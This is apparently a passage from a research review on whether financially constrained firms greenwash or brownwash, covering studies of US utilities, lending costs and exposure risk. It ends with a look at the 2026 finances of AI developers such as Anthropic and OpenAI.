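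Firms that missed either target didn't significantly change their conduct, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change. Other researchers have found clearer effects, which depend on the firm's starting point and how long it performed poorly.

In *How Financial Performance Aspirations Influence Environmental Investment Decisions*, Bortolotti, Boscari and colleagues (2025) studied 228 large firms around the world from 2013 to 2018. When a firm's profits fell short of its target, its environmental investment moved towards that of high-performing peers. The effect was strongest at firms that had been investing more than those peers, and these firms cut back.

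A shortfall can push firms in different directions. Suppose that successful firms in an industry spend 2% of revenue on environmental projects. A struggling firm that spends 3% might cut its spending towards 2%, while one that spends 1% might raise it. An average across the two would show no change. Bortolotti and colleagues interpret this as managers copying successful firms when they are unsure what to do.

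The firms that cut back fit the idea that poor results reduce action. But they had been investing more than successful firms and were moving down towards their level, so they may still have been investing a good deal. The firms also adjusted investment in their own operations more than in their supply chains. Firms that exceeded their targets moved away from their high-performing peers in their supply chain spending, so success didn't lead them all towards a common standard.

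Companies seem to act less responsibly when their problems last. In *Curse or blessing*, Li, Tang and Liu studied listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2019. Companies that missed their targets in several areas at once did more on environmental, social and governance matters, while companies that had missed them for a long time did less. One possible reason is that companies look for new approaches when problems first appear but run out of money for them if the problems continue.

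### Selling the clean plants

*Spring Cleaning* examines 646 US firms that had to report greenhouse gas emissions from their facilities between 2010 and 2018. Firms whose environmental performance fell further below target were more likely to sell facilities. Those that had also missed their financial targets tended to sell their cleaner facilities, probably because these sell for full price, while those that had met their financial targets tended to sell dirtier ones.

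This supports slack resources theory less than it first appears to. The firms with money used it to become greener, but a change of owner doesn't make a dirty plant cleaner.

Suppose a company owns two plants, each with revenue of $500 million a year. The clean one emits 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and the dirty one emits 900,000, so the company emits 1,000 tonnes per million dollars of revenue. If it is doing well and sells the dirty plant, that figure drops to 200. If it is doing badly and sells the clean plant, the figure rises to 1,800. Either way, total emissions from the two plants remain a million tonnes if the buyer runs the plant as before.

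This is a problem for any study that measures action by a firm's own emissions. The prosperous company would appear to have cut its emissions per dollar by 80% when it had only sold its pollution to someone else, and a score like the one Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki use would record a smaller gap. A sale could even make things worse if the buyer faces less scrutiny.

Whether a company greenwashes may also depend on an environmental target instead of a financial one. According to SKEMA Publika's *Legal Constraint*, a study of 6,944 companies in 15 countries found that a company's tendency to greenwash varies with whether its environmental performance is above or below a benchmark. Two equally profitable companies could therefore have different reasons to greenwash.

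### What other studies find about profit and greenwashing

Eckberg (2025), in *Sustainability performance and corporate greenwashing*, measures greenwashing by public accusations rather than gap scores. Research assistants searched websites, campaign groups' pages and social media for claims that companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index had greenwashed between 2011 and 2023. Four researchers then rated how serious each case was, from 0 to 1. The final sample covers 746 companies and 6,654 company-years, of which 377 had an accusation.

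More profitable companies were neither more nor less likely to face serious accusations, and debt made no significant difference. But companies that held more of their assets in cash had higher scores. Companies whose cash share was 10 percentage points higher scored about 0.012 higher. This is a large difference, because the average score was only about 0.04, counting company-years without an accusation as zero.

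Eckberg explains this with the free cash flow hypothesis, which the economist Michael Jensen proposed in 1986. Managers with a lot of cash don't have to justify their plans to lenders or new shareholders, so they can spend it on things that benefit themselves. They may prefer green publicity that improves their reputation to a costly new furnace.

Unlike a gap score, this measure doesn't automatically rise when a firm cuts its pollution control, so it is a better test of what companies claim. But it depends on whom campaigners and journalists choose to accuse, and they tend to pick large, familiar companies. Eckberg allows for size, industry and country, but a cash-rich company could still attract more attention than others of its size. And a large cash balance isn't always spare money, as noted earlier.

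Two other sources treat profit as a result of greenwashing rather than its cause. Mirova, an asset manager, summarises a study of 349 listed Chinese companies in which those that greenwashed more had a lower return on assets. The suggested reason is that companies spend money covering up false claims. *Greenwashing* (2024) uses a language model to score greenwashing in US companies' earnings calls. Companies with higher scores later had more environmental incidents and poorer operating performance.

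Together with two Chinese studies from the previous section, the results look like this:

| Study | Sample | Measure of greenwashing | Link with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki | 200 European firms, 2023 | Disclosure grade minus emissions performance | None found |
| Eckberg | 746 European firms, 2011–2023 | Seriousness of public accusations | None found |
| Fang and Liu | Listed Chinese companies, 2011–2022 | Disclosure score minus performance rating | Slightly positive |
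| Sun and colleagues | 2,991 listed Chinese companies, 2011–2021 | Items left out or reported without figures | Negative (higher scores at loss-makers) |
| Study summarised by Mirova | 349 listed Chinese companies, 2017–2020 | Disclosure score minus performance score | Negative |
| *Greenwashing* | US public companies, 2007–2021 | Language in earnings calls | Negative, with later performance |

Sun and colleagues' result is about companies that lose money, while Fang and Liu left out companies in obvious financial trouble. Both results could be right if greenwashing is more common at companies in trouble and at very prosperous ones than at those in between. The two studies also differ in whether they count silence as greenwashing, as the previous section explained.

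The contrast between Fang and Liu and the study Mirova summarises is harder to explain, because both subtract performance from disclosure at listed Chinese companies. One treats profit as the cause and the other as the effect, but that alone can't explain the contrast, because swapping cause and effect doesn't change the sign of a simple correlation. The difference must come from the companies, the years or the other factors the researchers took into account. Fang and Liu's link is so weak that a modest change in any of these could reverse it.

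In the US result, greenwashing is linked to weaker later performance, which is consistent with two explanations. Managers who expect a bad year may try to reassure investors with green talk, in which case weak prospects lead to greenwashing. But incidents and fines can also reduce profits after the talk, so the company may have been profitable when it made its claims.

Finally, Eckberg's study controls for cash when it estimates the effect of ROA, so it compares companies with similar amounts of cash. If profits encourage greenwashing by adding to a company's cash, that effect will appear in the estimate for cash rather than the one for ROA. The lack of a link with ROA would then mean only that profit makes no difference once a company has paid it out to shareholders or spent it.

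## When do low profits make a firm understate its green record?

Low profits can lead a firm to understate its green record when its most important audience is shareholders who see green spending as a waste of their money. The main evidence comes from *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014), a study of US electric utilities. Lower profits were associated with understating emission cuts among utilities that had to compete, but with exaggerating them among utilities whose returns were set by regulators.

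### A registry with loose rules

A 1992 US law required the Department of Energy to set up a public registry where companies could record cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. According to the department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), the law called for "accurate" and "voluntary" reports, but companies could count reductions however they achieved them, even by closing a plant. Participating companies got publicity and better relations with regulators, and consultants advised them that voluntary cuts might delay regulation.

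The registry left most of the important choices to the company. The company could report on the whole firm or a single project, and it could compare its emissions with a past year or with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. It could report total emissions or emissions per unit of output, and could include emission cuts made elsewhere, for example by customers who used less electricity.

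Suppose a utility sells more power and its emissions rise by 300,000 tonnes. In the same year it refits one plant, which then emits 200,000 tonnes less than it otherwise would have. The rules allow the utility to report a reduction of 200,000 tonnes. They also allow another utility, which refits five plants and cuts its emissions by a million tonnes, to report only one of the projects.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared the reductions in the registry with actual emissions. About 60% of the participating companies had increased their emissions, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, while companies that stayed out tended to reduce theirs. When Kim and Lyon examined the participants individually, they found that many had understated their cuts, even though the overall pattern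 looked like greenwashing.

### How Kim and Lyon measured misstatement

They scored each utility in each year like this:

score = (R − A) ÷ R

R is the reduction the utility reported and A is the reduction it actually achieved. A positive score means that it overstated its cuts, and a negative score means that it understated them:

| Invented utility | Reported (tonnes) | Actual (tonnes) | Score |
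|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates its cuts | 100,000 | 60,000 | +40% |
| Reports a cut while emissions rise | 100,000 | −50,000 | +150% |
| Understates its cuts | 100,000 | 150,000 | −50% |

Kim and Lyon divided by the reported reduction because the actual reduction is negative whenever emissions rise. This makes the score very sensitive when a utility reports a small reduction. If the last utility in the table had reported only 10,000 tonnes, its score would have been −1,400%. A utility that reported nothing would have no score, so the measure leaves out the most extreme understatement.

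Kim and Lyon calculated the actual reductions from the fuel figures that utilities must file with the federal energy regulator, rather than from what utilities told the registry. A company officer has to certify these figures, an outside accountant has to confirm them, and errors can bring heavy penalties. Power stations had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, so the carbon in the fuel ended up in the air. Coal contains about 26 million tonnes of carbon per quadrillion British thermal units, and natural gas about 14.5 million. A utility that switched from coal to the same amount of energy from gas therefore cut its carbon emissions by 44%.

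The sample covers 54 investor-owned utilities from 1995 to 2003, with 396 observations. The average score was 2.5% and scores near zero were the most common, so many utilities reported fairly accurately. But the standard deviation was 54 percentage points, which means large errors in both directions were also common.

### Growing utilities overstated their cuts

Kim and Lyon compared each utility with itself over time. When a utility's output grew 10 percentage points faster, its score was about 2.4 points higher.

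The effect was larger where firms faced less scrutiny. In a state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large US environmental group, 10 percentage points of extra growth went with a score 6.3 points higher. In a state with average membership, about 1.7 per thousand residents, the difference was 2.3 points. (Kim and Lyon's text gives 63.2 and 22.6 points for "one percent" of growth, but their data record growth as a fraction, so those figures are for 100 percentage points.) Growing utilities also exaggerated less in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws more often, and in states that took more enforcement actions.

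A growing firm can get a high score without being dishonest. The utility that refitted one plant while selling more power would count as overstating its cuts, even though the project was real. Kim and Lyon's analysis takes account of the yearly change in each utility's emissions, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Profit worked in opposite directions

In the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition. Before that, regulators allowed each utility a fair return on its investments, so its shareholders had less reason to worry about its environmental spending. Deregulation removed this protection. Of the 54 utilities, 22 operated in at least one state that deregulated.

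Kim and Lyon measured profit as net income in dollars. The average was $166 million a year. Their estimates imply these differences in score:

| | No profit | Profit of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated market | 0 (starting point) | −3.3 points |
| Deregulated market | −19.1 points | −14.4 points |

Competition mattered much more than profit. A $100 million fall in profit was associated with 1.6 points more understatement in a deregulated market, but 1.1 points more *over*statement in a regulated one.

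Kim and Lyon estimated a single effect of profit for all the utilities and found it was close to zero, because the two effects cancelled out. The same could happen in studies of return on assets that pool firms with different audiences.

Environmental groups also seem to have limited understatement, but the figures are hard to believe. In a deregulated state with no Sierra Club members, a $100 million fall in profit was associated with 18.8 points more understatement. At average membership, the figure was 13.3 points, still about eight times the main estimate of 1.6. The largest profits and losses at deregulated utilities came from states with more than twice the average membership, by a rough calculation from Kim and Lyon's summary statistics, so a few utilities in those states may have a large influence on the results. The estimates are also significant only at the 10% level.

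### Why the audience matters

Kim and Lyon argue that a firm shapes its claims for whoever's support it needs most urgently. A growing utility may need a new air pollution permit each time it builds or substantially modifies a plant, and local people can object to the project. Research they cite found that regulators issued permits more readily to firms that had made voluntary environmental improvements, and inspected those firms less often. A reported emission cut could therefore help a utility expand on schedule.

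Shareholders may see the same emissions cut as a cost. Kim and Lyon cite two studies in which US companies' share prices fell by about 1% after the companies announced voluntary cuts in emissions. A firm with healthy profits can probably ignore this, but when profits are low, angry shareholders may sell their shares or replace the managers. Lyon says in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". In Fordham University's *Faculty Research with Eun-Hee Kim*, Kim explains that struggling firms play down their environmental work so that shareholders don't accuse them of diverting money from more profitable uses.

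This could also explain why low profits went with exaggeration in regulated markets, which Kim and Lyon had not predicted. A regulated utility that wants higher profits usually has to persuade a regulator to let it charge more, so it has a reason to look green. Kim and Lyon did not test this explanation.

Kim and Lyon tested another implication of their argument. If growing utilities exaggerate because they need permits, their own growth should matter, not whether they are growing faster than other utilities. Investors can move their money to a more profitable company, so profit relative to other utilities should matter too. Kim and Lyon report that the results mostly fit this pattern. The evidence on profit is reasonable, but the evidence on growth is weak. In the version of the analysis they used for this test, neither a utility's own growth nor its growth relative to the industry median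 was statistically significant, and the estimated effects were almost the same (23.0 and 23.2).

Differences in audience help to reconcile these results with the Chinese evidence that firms short of money greenwash more. A flattering environmental report could help a Chinese company get a bank loan, but it might have worried the shareholders of an American utility in 2000.

### Reasons for caution

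The utilities in the study had volunteered to report to the registry. Companies that stayed out of the registry were more likely to be shrinking, and they tended to reduce their emissions without reporting the reductions to it. Kim and Lyon therefore suspect that understatement is more common among companies in general than in their sample.

Deregulation may also have made some utilities seem to understate their cuts. Some sold power stations when their markets opened to competition. A utility that sells a coal plant burns less coal, so it appears to have cut its emissions sharply. If it honestly leaves the sale out of the cuts it reports, it gets a negative score. The adjustment for yearly changes in emissions should also help here, but if a utility compares itself with 1990, a sale would affect its score for years.

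Profit in dollars is a crude measure, because a loss of $100 million might ruin a small utility but barely affect a large one. Kim and Lyon's results on profit still held when they compared each utility's profit with the amount expected from its revenue. But they did not measure whether a utility could raise money, so their study is about poor performance rather than financial constraint.

Most importantly, the data cover one unusual industry and end in 2003. Funds that seek out green companies have grown a lot since then, so shareholders may now respond differently to the same claim.

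### Later research on silence

Researchers have since studied understatement in many other industries, but most have looked at successful firms rather than struggling ones. Huang, Francoeur and Brammer (2022), in *What drives and curbs brownwashing?*, analysed 5,459 observations from 2007 to 2017 and found that industry leaders understated their environmental performance. They concluded that leaders do this to avoid pressure from peers and too much outside attention.

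*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) offers a reason for understatement that has nothing to do with profits. In its model, public claims attract scrutiny, which even a well-run company sometimes fails. Suppose that a well-run company passes 80% of the time and a badly run one 40% of the time. If investors are already 90% sure that a company is well run, a pass raises their confidence to only 95%, while a failure lowers it to 75%. A well-run company can therefore expect to gain less than one percentage point from scrutiny. If investors are only 35% sure, a pass raises their confidence to 52% and a failure lowers it to 15%, so the expected gain is almost 10 points. The company with the better reputation therefore has less reason to make public claims.

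The study tests this on 1,512 large companies around the world from 2003 to 2022. It scores each company's actions using 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has committed to reducing pollution, and its disclosure using 24 others. Disclosure rose with action up to a point and then fell. Where that point lies is uncertain. On a scale of action from 0 to 1, it was about 0.80 in the simpler analyses but 0.45 in those that accounted for each company's fixed characteristics and its disclosure the year before. In one set of tests that left out the previous year's disclosure, disclosure levelled off but did not fall.

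*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* does not test whether low profits lead to silence, but it includes a result on debt. Companies with less debt than the median began to keep quiet about their green record at a lower level of green action than companies with more debt. The paper interprets low debt as a sign of a riskier company, but it can equally mean that a company has little need to borrow. On that reading, the companies under less financial pressure went quiet sooner, which would be surprising if money trouble were the main cause of silence.

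*Fostering Sustainability Integrity* (2025) classifies 34.5% of 15,081 observations of listed Chinese companies as brownwashing. A company counts as brownwashing in a given year if regulators did not fine it for an environmental offence and its annual report used fewer green words than was typical in its industry. Roughly half of all companies will use fewer green words than the median, and avoiding a fine is only a small achievement, so this share is a poor guide to how many companies hide real successes. The study adjusts for profitability but doesn't examine its effect, and it leaves out companies in obvious financial trouble.

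The most direct support for Kim and Lyon's explanation comes from Catherine Summers, Wren Montgomery and Jennifer Robertson's interviews with more than 50 North American wineries that had strong environmental practices. Many of the wineries deliberately kept quiet about these practices. *Why Some Sustainable Companies ‘Greenhush’ — or Brownwash — Their Own Practices*, the Erb Institute's summary of the research, gives one reason as fear that investors or colleagues would object to the cost. This fear can exist even when the practices don't cost more. An executive at one winery said that its farming costs per acre were below the industry standard.

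The wineries gave many other reasons. Some didn't want to seem like hippies, and others were disgusted by competitors' greenwashing. Some found certification and reporting too expensive or restrictive.

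## Does greenwashing bring a firm cheaper money?

Greenwashing probably doesn't bring a firm cheaper money in the long run, at least for large companies in rich countries. Companies whose environmental disclosure is better than their conduct seem to pay slightly more for their debt than others do. This counts against the idea that constrained firms greenwash to attract capital, since the claims would have to persuade lenders or investors. But it doesn't refute the idea, because a false claim can save a dirty firm money even if that firm still pays more than a clean one.

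### What would show that exaggeration works?

Lenders might reward a firm for being clean, for publishing a full report, or for publishing a report that makes it look cleaner than it is. Only the last would give a dirty firm a reason to exaggerate, but the three are easy to confuse. For example, in *Environmental Performance and Financial Constraints in Emerging Markets*, Agyei-Boapeah, Ciftci and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cheng and others once as evidence that responsible performance eases financial constraints and once as evidence that disclosure does.

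Some invented interest rates show why the difference matters:

| | Poor performance | Good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Short report | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Full, flattering report | 5.8% | 5.4% |

Here lenders reward both performance and disclosure. A dirty firm saves 0.2 percentage points by publishing the flattering report, so greenwashing pays.

A researcher who subtracts performance from disclosure would conclude the opposite, because greenwashing then appears to make debt more expensive. The dirty firm with the flattering report has the largest gap and pays 5.8%. The clean firm that says little has the most negative gap and pays 5.7%, which is also the average rate for the two firms with no gap. The score produces this result because it mixes the benefit of talking with the penalty for being dirty. To test the motive, a researcher has to compare firms that perform equally badly but make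 different claims.

### Does a greener business get money more easily?

Greenwashing seems to bring a firm cheaper money. Agyei-Boapeah and colleagues studied more than 8,500 observations of firms in 24 emerging markets from 2003 to 2020, and found that firms whose environmental performance was one standard deviation better were 26% less financially constrained. The link was stronger in countries that produce more than 1% of the world's emissions.

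*Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* (2026) examines *green revenue* at 13,168 firms in 71 countries from 2014 to 2024. Green revenue is the share of sales that comes from environmentally beneficial activities such as renewable energy. That share is above zero in about a quarter of the observations.

The main measure of constraint is how closely a firm's investment follows its own cash flow. A firm that can borrow easily can build a factory in a poor year, while a constrained firm has to wait until it has earned the money. For every extra $100 of cash flow, firms with green revenue raised their investment by about $2.90 less than other firms did, which suggests they depended less on their own cash. The difference was larger among heavy emitters, the quarter of firms with the highest emissions per dollar of assets relative to their industry.

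This measure of constraint has a poor reputation. In 1997, Kaplan and Zingales found that, among the manufacturers they studied, investment followed cash flow most closely at the firms that seemed least constrained. However, the result also held when constraint was measured by the Whited-Wu index, the size-age index, or whether a firm paid dividends. Firms with green revenue were also more likely to get a syndicated loan, which several banks make together, but their loans were smaller.

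Easier financing could also lead firms into green business, since Hong and colleagues' model predicts that less constrained firms do more good. *Low-Carbon Transition Capacity* tries to rule this out with national surveys of opinion on climate change. Public concern may push firms into green business for reasons unrelated to their finances, so a link between that concern and easier financing would suggest that green business helps firms get financing. But where the public worries about the climate, banks may also favour green borrowers and governments may subsidise them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of green business.

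A firm earns green revenue only if customers buy something, so none of this is evidence that greenwashing works, but it does show what a greenwasher stands to gain. If a real green business helps heavy emitters most, a convincing imitation might also help them most.

### Does disclosure help by itself?

A lender that knows little about a borrower may charge a higher rate in case the borrower's record is bad. An honest report can lower the rate even if it shows an average record, because it rules out a terrible one.

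The best evidence comes from a Chinese rule that made some companies publish social responsibility reports. Xu and others (2021), as described by Taddeo and colleagues, found that these companies' cost of debt fell afterwards. The companies had to report, so a sudden wish to impress lenders can't explain the fall. It was larger at companies with better responsibility scores and fuller reports, so disclosure seems to help most when a company has good conduct to report.

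### The cost of debt at 411 US companies

Taddeo and colleagues studied 411 S&P 500 companies from 2014 to 2023, with 3,322 observations. They subtracted each company's standardised LSEG performance score from its standardised Bloomberg disclosure score and compared the gap with the company's after-tax cost of debt a year later, which averaged 2.54%.

They split the gap into two parts. The lasting part is a company's average gap over the whole period, which shows whether it habitually discloses more than its performance justifies. The short-term part is the difference between a given year's gap and that average. If a company's gap is usually 0.5 but reaches 0.8 one year, the lasting part is 0.5 and the short-term part is 0.3.

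| Part of the gap | Difference in cost of debt per unit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | +9.1 basis points | +3.8 to +14.4 |
| Short-term | −3.9 basis points | −9.0 to +1.2 |

(A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The intervals follow from the standard errors that Taddeo and colleagues report.)

The lasting difference is small. A company whose average gap was one standard deviation wider paid about 6 basis points more, or $600,000 a year on debts of $1 billion. A similar difference in leverage was associated with about 18 basis points. The estimate per unit of the gap fell to 6.8 basis points when Taddeo and colleagues lowered the performance scores of companies involved in scandals, and rose to between 11 and 12 when they compared only companies with similar finances.

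Taddeo and colleagues conclude that lenders treat greenwashing as a lasting trait and charge more interest because of it. Their analysis controls for size, profitability, growth and debt, but not for environmental performance separately from the gap. If lenders ignored reports and charged companies with poor environmental performance more, the lasting gap would still be associated with more expensive debt.

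The short-term estimate is closer to what a constrained firm would care about, because it compares a company with itself. It suggests *cheaper* debt after a year of unusual exaggeration, but it isn't statistically significant. There may be no effect, though a modest temporary saving is still possible.

The cost of debt is also sometimes an estimate rather than a rate that a lender charged. When Bloomberg has no market yields for a company's bonds, it estimates the cost from the company's credit rating, and it assumes the same middling rating for every unrated company. The sample includes only companies that were in the S&P 500 in 2023, so it leaves out any that had collapsed or shrunk out of the index by then. Companies in the S&P 500 are also among the least likely in the world to have trouble getting a loan.

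Research on other lenders has similar findings. *Behind the green mirage* (2025) reports that greenwashing raised both the cost of debt and credit risk at 1,276 listed European firms between 2002 and 2022. *Corporate Greenwashing, Environmental Disclosure Regulation, and Cost of Bank Loans*, a doctoral thesis covering 38 countries from 2005 to 2019, found that banks charged greenwashing firms more for loans, but only after the Paris climate agreement took effect in 2016.

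### Cheaper capital through more debt

*How Greenwashing Affects Firm Risk* (Gregory, 2024) seems at first to contradict this. Gregory scored 3,973 companies in 70 countries for greenwashing by comparing how well each communicated its sustainability strategy with how well it handled emissions and resources. The highest-scoring quarter had an average cost of capital of 7.68%, compared with 7.87% for the lowest-scoring quarter, which did better than they claimed.

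This figure is the *weighted average cost of capital*, which combines what a company pays its lenders with the return its shareholders expect. Debt is usually cheaper than equity, so a company can lower the average just by borrowing more. A company that pays 4% on debt and 10% on equity has an average cost of 8.8% with 20% debt and 8.2% with 30% debt, even though neither rate has changed.

Gregory suggests that this is what happened. The greenwashers paid about the same for debt as the other group (4.04% against 4.00%), and the difference in their cost of equity wasn't significant, but debt made up 26.6% of their capital instead of 25.6%. That one-point shift from equity to debt is too small to explain the whole difference, though. Even if equity cost 14%, the shift would lower the average cost by only about 0.1 points, roughly half of the 0.19 that Gregory found. The rest may come from other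 differences between the groups. The greenwashers were larger, for example, and more often based in politically stable countries.

When Gregory took such factors into account, greenwashing had no significant effect on the cost of capital in the sample as a whole or in developed markets. In emerging markets, it was associated with a cost of debt 0.72 percentage points lower and an overall cost of capital 0.26 points lower. Judging by the notes to his tables, these figures compare the top quarter of greenwashers with everyone else. This is the best evidence that greenwashing brings cheaper money, and it comes from where one would expect financial constraints to matter most. But the difference is several times larger than the penalty in the US study, so it is a little hard to believe without confirmation.

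Talk could lower a company's borrowing costs by raising its rating. Gregory compared LSEG's overall rating with its component scores. A company that scored 10 points higher for communicating its strategy had an overall rating about 3.4 points higher, while 10 more points for emissions made almost no difference. Higher ratings went with cheaper debt. A lender that relies on the rating may therefore lend more cheaply to a company because of its talk, even without reading its claims.

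This finding also weakens the US result, because Taddeo and colleagues used LSEG's rating to measure performance. If the rating largely reflects communication, the gap they measured is partly a difference between two measures of communication.

### Scandals at technology companies

In *Seeing through the haze*, Horobet, Smedoiu-Popoviciu and colleagues (2024) studied 692 technology companies in 55 countries from 2014 to 2021. They measured greenwashing with a score for media controversies, which is a poor substitute because it can include companies that pollute but never claimed to be clean, and miss companies whose greenwashing goes undetected.

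They report that companies with more controversies of all kinds paid less for equity and more for debt. They suggest that shareholders overlooked scandals because they expected growth, while lenders worried more about being repaid. The effects are tiny. A controversy score 10% higher went with a cost of equity about 0.1% lower, which would take the average from 8.2% to roughly 8.19%. (Horobet and colleagues describe much larger effects, apparently because they misread the units of their estimates.)

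They may also have read the scale backwards. They treat 100 as the most controversial score, but the average company scored 91. A high score seems more likely to mean few scandals, since most technology companies can't have been close to the worst possible record. In that case the findings reverse, and companies with more scandals paid more for equity and less for debt.

The results for environmental controversies are even less clear. According to the study's summary, controversies raised every kind of financing cost, but most of the estimates in its tables are negative, and its discussion describes a reduction. Relying on this study for either side of the argument would be unwise.

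### Which came first?

Suppose a cement company can borrow at 5% in 2021 and publishes false claims about its emissions. A newspaper exposes the claims in 2022. In 2023 its bank demands 7%, so the company cancels a new kiln that would have earned 6%. It now fits the definition of a financially constrained firm. A researcher who averages the data from 2021 to 2023 will find greenwashing and constraint in the same company, and may conclude that it greenwashed because it was short of money, when the shortage actually resulted from the greenwashing.

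Research on the cost of debt has the same problem in the opposite direction. A company that has always paid a lot to borrow may start to greenwash in the hope of a better rate. The lasting part of the gap in the US study is an average over the period, so it can't show whether the greenwashing or the high borrowing costs came first. Zhang's link between constraint and greenwashing could be the same correlation, interpreted with cause and effect reversed. Bad management could also cause both greenwashing and high borrowing costs.

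Taddeo and colleagues tried to address this by using the average greenwashing score of other companies in the same sector to predict a company's own. The lasting gap was still associated with more expensive debt. But this method works only if greenwashing elsewhere in the sector is otherwise unrelated to the company's borrowing costs. That condition could fail in a bad year for oil, when most oil companies might greenwash more and also pay more to borrow. Gregory found that debt had no significant effect on greenwashing. He thinks it more likely that greenwashing comes before heavy borrowing, though he says the causal chain is unclear.

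Researchers would need two kinds of event to separate the two directions of causation. An event like the 2004 tax holiday could show whether a shortage of money causes greenwashing. An event that changes what firms can claim, but not their finances, could show whether greenwashing changes their cost of financing.

New laws against greenwashing could provide the second test. If exaggeration had been getting firms cheaper money, those that used to exaggerate should pay more once they have to stop, compared with firms that never did. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against misleading environmental claims in 2012, and research on US corporate bonds that uses this event concludes that greenwashing makes borrowing more expensive. Canada passed a law against greenwashing in 2024 and amended it in 2025, according to the Smith School of Business. But such laws also add compliance costs, and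 *From Symbolic to Substantive* (2026) argues that they could also help firms by making their remaining claims more believable.

Data on individual loans would reveal more than yearly averages. Researchers could compare a company's interest rates before it made a false claim, between the claim and its exposure, and after the exposure. Rates of 6.0%, 5.8% and 6.5% would show that the claim lowered the company's rate until it was exposed. An average over all three periods would show only that greenwashing raises borrowing costs. Researchers could also run an experiment in which loan officers assess applications that are identical except for a green claim added to some at random.

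### Why greenwash if it doesn't pay on average?

A dirty firm that wants a loan compares the rate it would get with a false claim to the rate it would get if it said nothing or cleaned up, not to the average greenwasher's rate. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (2024) models firms that can lower their cost of capital through real improvements or through communication. Investors can't see how green a firm is, so they rely on a rating agency's score. The cost of real improvement rises with the square of its size, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. A firm that needs a much higher score therefore has a reason to get part of the increase through communication.

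The chance of getting caught also matters. *Greenwashing: Do Investors, Markets and Boards Really Care?* (Ongena, Akyildirim and colleagues, 2024) links greenwashing to an average fall of 0.63% in a company's share price, after allowing for market movements. Suppose a company has shares worth $5 billion and debts of $2 billion, and a false claim lowers its interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, saving it $2 million a year. If exposure would cost its shareholders 0.63%, or $31.5 million, the claim pays as long as the chance of exposure is below about 6.3% a year.

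That is close to the 5.7% of company-years in which campaigners or journalists accused large European companies in Eckberg's data. Companies that exaggerate presumably face a higher risk, and some face a larger penalty. Horobet and colleagues cite Du (2015), in which Chinese companies lost 2% to 3% of their share value when they were exposed. With a loss of 2.5%, the invented company should stay honest unless the annual chance of exposure is below 1.6%.

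A manager may see it differently. If the chance of exposure is 5.7% a year, a false claim has a 44% chance of being exposed within ten years but only an 11% chance within two. A manager who needs a loan this year and expects to leave in two can take credit for the cheaper loan and will probably be gone before any scandal. This can happen even if the company isn't near bankruptcy, as long as the manager's horizon is shorter than the company's.

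Some firms may also greenwash for customers or regulators and accept slightly more expensive debt as a side effect.

Finally, a constrained firm may care more about whether it gets a loan than about the rate. If a bank would otherwise refuse to lend, the firm might be willing to pay an extra 9 basis points. Studies of borrowing costs can't measure this benefit, because a firm that no bank will lend to has no interest rate to record.

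## Are AI developers short of money in the sense these studies use?

AI developers mostly weren't short of money in this sense at the end of 2026. OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter, but a loss isn't the same as a financial constraint, and investors were still eager to buy shares in AI developers. Anthropic, the developer with the fullest public accounts, could raise almost as much money as it wanted. But it was short of computing capacity, and it had promised to buy so much capacity in future years that a slump could leave it short of money too.

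### The finances in late 2026

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) report these results. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, and *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its numbers from SpaceX's quarterly filing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. Its figures come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on, and the Chinese news report *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) relays them in some detail.

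| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX's AI segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares | SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit |
| Result without pay in shares, as a share of revenue | +15% | −109% | – |
| Type of source | Company filing | Press report of investor documents | Company filing |

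Anthropic's 15% also leaves out a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. On that basis it made about $2.5 billion, while OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI had lost $1.50 per dollar in the previous quarter, so its revenue is growing faster than its losses. 金融界 points out that an operating loss isn't the same as the cash a company uses up.

Anthropic's *net* loss is much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Nearly all of it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic therefore reported a loss of about $104 billion in nine months mainly because investors valued it more highly. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026),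 its business brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half. A researcher who used return on assets to find struggling AI developers would still put Anthropic near the top of the list.

Google, Microsoft and Meta fund their AI work mainly from the profits of older businesses, such as advertising and office software. They are the closest equivalent to the firms with financial slack in the environmental research. They also gain from money smaller developers raise. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services.

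### Can they raise more?

Anthropic's share sale comes close to showing how much its cost of capital rises as it raises more. On 17 November, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, including some from existing shareholders. The next day it set the price at $83 and raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is about 980 million shares, so investors bought almost a fifth more than planned, at a higher price.

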